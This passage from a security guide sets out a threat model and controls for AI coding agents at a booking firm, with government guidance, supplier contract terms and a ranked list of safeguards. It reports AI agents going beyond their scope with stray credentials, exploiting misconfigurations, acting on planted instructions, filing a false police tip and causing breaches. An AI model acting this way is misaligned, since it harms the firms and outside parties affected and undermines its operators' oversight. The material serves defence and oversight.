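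- In July and every six months after that, redraw the map of routes and review the threat sources. A new supplier or permission should prompt an earlier review.

If the 60 tickets produced a clean result, the firm could be about 95 per cent confident that the agent misuses a credential in fewer than 5 per cent of similar cases. But if the agent handles 400 tasks a day and 5 per cent are blocked, a 5 per cent misuse rate would still mean one unauthorised attempt a day. A clean result therefore can't justify leaving a real credential in the script, although the test can still reveal a bad model.

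| Part of the threat model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threat sources | Criminals and members of staff | Also attackers' agents, the firm's own agents, and undirected agents from elsewhere |
| Trust boundaries | The web application, the repository and the cloud account | Also the package mirror, text in tickets and the right to deploy |
| Attack paths | One chain for each attacker | A map of every route from each starting point |
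| The agent's identity | A developer's long-lived token | Its own identity, with a new token for each run |
| Live deployment | The agent can do it | A person approves with a separate key |
| Unclear cases | The agent decides | The run pauses, and a person decides |
| Response | Security staff read alerts at nine each morning | Anyone can halt a run, and a decoy revokes tokens automatically |
| Review | Once a year | Twice a year, and after any major change |

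### What governments ask for

Government guidance supports most of this model, but each document covers only part of the problem, and the guidance is voluntary for a firm like this one.

The six agencies published their joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). They want organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They don't define low-risk work precisely, but suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. On that basis, the booking firm's agent could reasonably deploy to a test account but not to the live one. The guidance lists more than 100 practices without ranking them, and sets no response times. It concentrates on agents that an organisation builds or runs, so for the gym, the customer's assistant would fall outside it.

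The NCSC's August advice is more practical and sets out four levels of network restriction. The loosest allows unrestricted access, while the strictest allows no external network and uses a locally hosted model. The booking firm would fall between the two. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should separate the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible. The NCSC also encourages operators to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to identify. Criminals won't do this, but it would help a victim recognise a supplier's stray agent much sooner. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace this advice.

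In October, three American agencies published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort of its kind, although the joint guidance came out five months earlier. In the October document, the agencies define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits or oversight. They also cover near misses, and tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

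The definition treats actions that result from an attacker's planted instructions as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. BeyondTrust objects that investigators seldom know at first why an agent acted. This seems right, and the booking firm should respond the same way to either cause. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga adds that the document isn't written for the organisations that agents break into. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that AI developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He also notes that the document's list of things to monitor omits accounts and access tokens, which an ordinary company's agent uses to do its work.

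The NCSC's November advice on defending against attackers' agents recommends limits on how fast an account can make requests, error messages that reveal nothing useful, and decoys where no legitimate user would go. These measures should also work against an undirected agent, because they don't depend on intent. They are less relevant to an agent the firm itself has let in.

| Guidance | Most useful request | Main omission for the booking firm |
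|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May | Keep agents to low-risk tasks and let people decide what needs approval | Priorities, response times and other people's agents |
| NCSC, August | Map indirect access and be able to halt everything immediately | A final version, which is still to come |
| American agencies, October | Plan for agents that find gaps, and record near misses | Victims, and planted instructions as a cause |
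| NCSC, November | Set rate limits and decoys against automated attacks | The firm's own agents |

### Terms for suppliers

Many firms will rent a coding agent rather than run their own, so part of the threat model belongs in a contract. The joint guidance advises organisations to verify outside components and define who is legally accountable, but gives no sample contract terms. The booking firm should ask for four things.

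As proof of isolation, the firm should ask for a dated test of every direct and indirect route out of the supplier's environment. Someone other than the team that built the environment should run the test and repeat it after major changes. The firm should also ask which protections all the supplier's customers share.

The supplier holds the full record of what a hosted agent did, while the firm has the logs from its own login service, repository and cloud account. The contract should require the supplier to hand over the agent's record within a day of a request, including the actions that controls blocked. The firm should store its own logs where the agent can't alter them and keep them for at least a year. A TechRadar article cites delays of 72 days before anyone detected a false police tip from an Anthropic model, 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia, and about four months before Google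 confirmed a breach by Gemini. A firm that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had six days left to investigate the Australian case and no logs from the time of the Google breach.

The notification period should start when the supplier has reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the first notice should be due within 24 hours, even if it is incomplete. The duty to notify should depend on what the agent did, because if the contract copied the American definition of a control incident, a supplier might argue that it need not report an action caused by a planted instruction.

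Liability is the hardest term to negotiate. Suppose the supplier charges $60,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees. If its agent destroys the $500,000 database, the booking firm bears $440,000 of the loss. A higher cap helps only if the supplier can pay, and a fault that hits 100 similar customers at once would cost $50 million, so the firm should also ask for evidence of insurance. Both parties may be at fault, for instance if the supplier's agent went out of scope using a credential the firm left in a script. One reasonable split makes the supplier responsible for the model and its isolation, and the firm responsible for the permissions it granted.

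A firm of 180 people may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, but it can still reduce what the agent can reach. It has no contract with the operator of an undirected agent, so it would need its own insurance or a legal claim.

### Costs and priorities

Tight permissions make an agent less useful. If 5 per cent of the firm's 400 daily tasks end with a question that takes ten minutes to answer, developers spend three hours and 20 minutes a day answering questions. The firm can look for common causes, such as one missing package permission, and relax only the limits responsible. The six agencies advise putting reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. This advice is sensible for live customer data but too strict for a test account that the firm can rebuild in minutes.

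Approval fatigue is a more serious problem because it can make a control useless without anyone noticing. BeyondTrust research reported by Lebanon24 found that coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks from roughly 132,000 requests, or about 9.7 per request. If every command needed approval, a developer who made ten requests a day would have to approve 97 commands and would soon stop reading them. If the booking firm requires approval only for live deployments, deletions and outside messages, and these make up one command in 200, the whole company would have about 19 approvals a day.

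Smaller firms are less able to do any of this. Koch notes that they often lack round-the-clock monitoring and dedicated cloud security staff, and cites a European survey in which 57 per cent of small and medium-sized firms said a cyber incident would probably put them out of business. In Britain, the government points businesses to its Cyber Essentials certification scheme and the NCSC's free Early Warning service, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Both are good starting points, but neither sets limits on what a coding agent may do.

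The ranking below is a judgement for the booking firm, with rough estimates of the work involved.

| Rank | Measure | Main effect | Effort | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove stored credentials and separate the test and live accounts | Breaks both attack paths early | Days | Little |
| 2 | Require a person with a separate key for live deployments | Blocks three of the four mapped routes | A day | Minutes per release |
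| 3 | Plant decoy credentials that revoke tokens automatically | Catches both kinds of agent, even at night | A day | Almost none |
| 4 | Let anyone halt a run, and rehearse it | Shortens any incident | A day, then an hour a quarter | Some false stops |
| 5 | Write the scope and pause runs after repeated refusals | Reduces straying by the firm's own agent | Days | About 20 questions a day |
| 6 | Use phishing-resistant logins and short-lived tokens | Makes stolen credentials less useful | Weeks | Little |
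| 7 | Keep protected logs for a year | Makes late investigation possible | Days, plus storage | None |
| 8 | Give the package mirror no route to the internet | Closes an indirect way out | Weeks | Waits for new packages |
| 9 | Renegotiate supplier terms | Speeds up warnings and recovers some losses | Months | None |
| 10 | Run AI agents that continuously test the controls | Finds gaps after changes | Permanent staff time | Some disruption |

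Koch's roadmap starts with phishing-resistant logins and email security, which makes sense for a firm without agents of its own. The booking firm's agent already has a valid login, so better logins would not stop it from using a stray credential. The top two measures take only a few days and also restrict outsiders. Continuous testing ranks last because two security staff couldn't keep up with the findings, though a large company might rank it much higher.

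A five-person company could skip much of the list by never giving its agent a deployment role. A developer would then install each release by hand. The company would still have to make sure the agent can't access live credentials.
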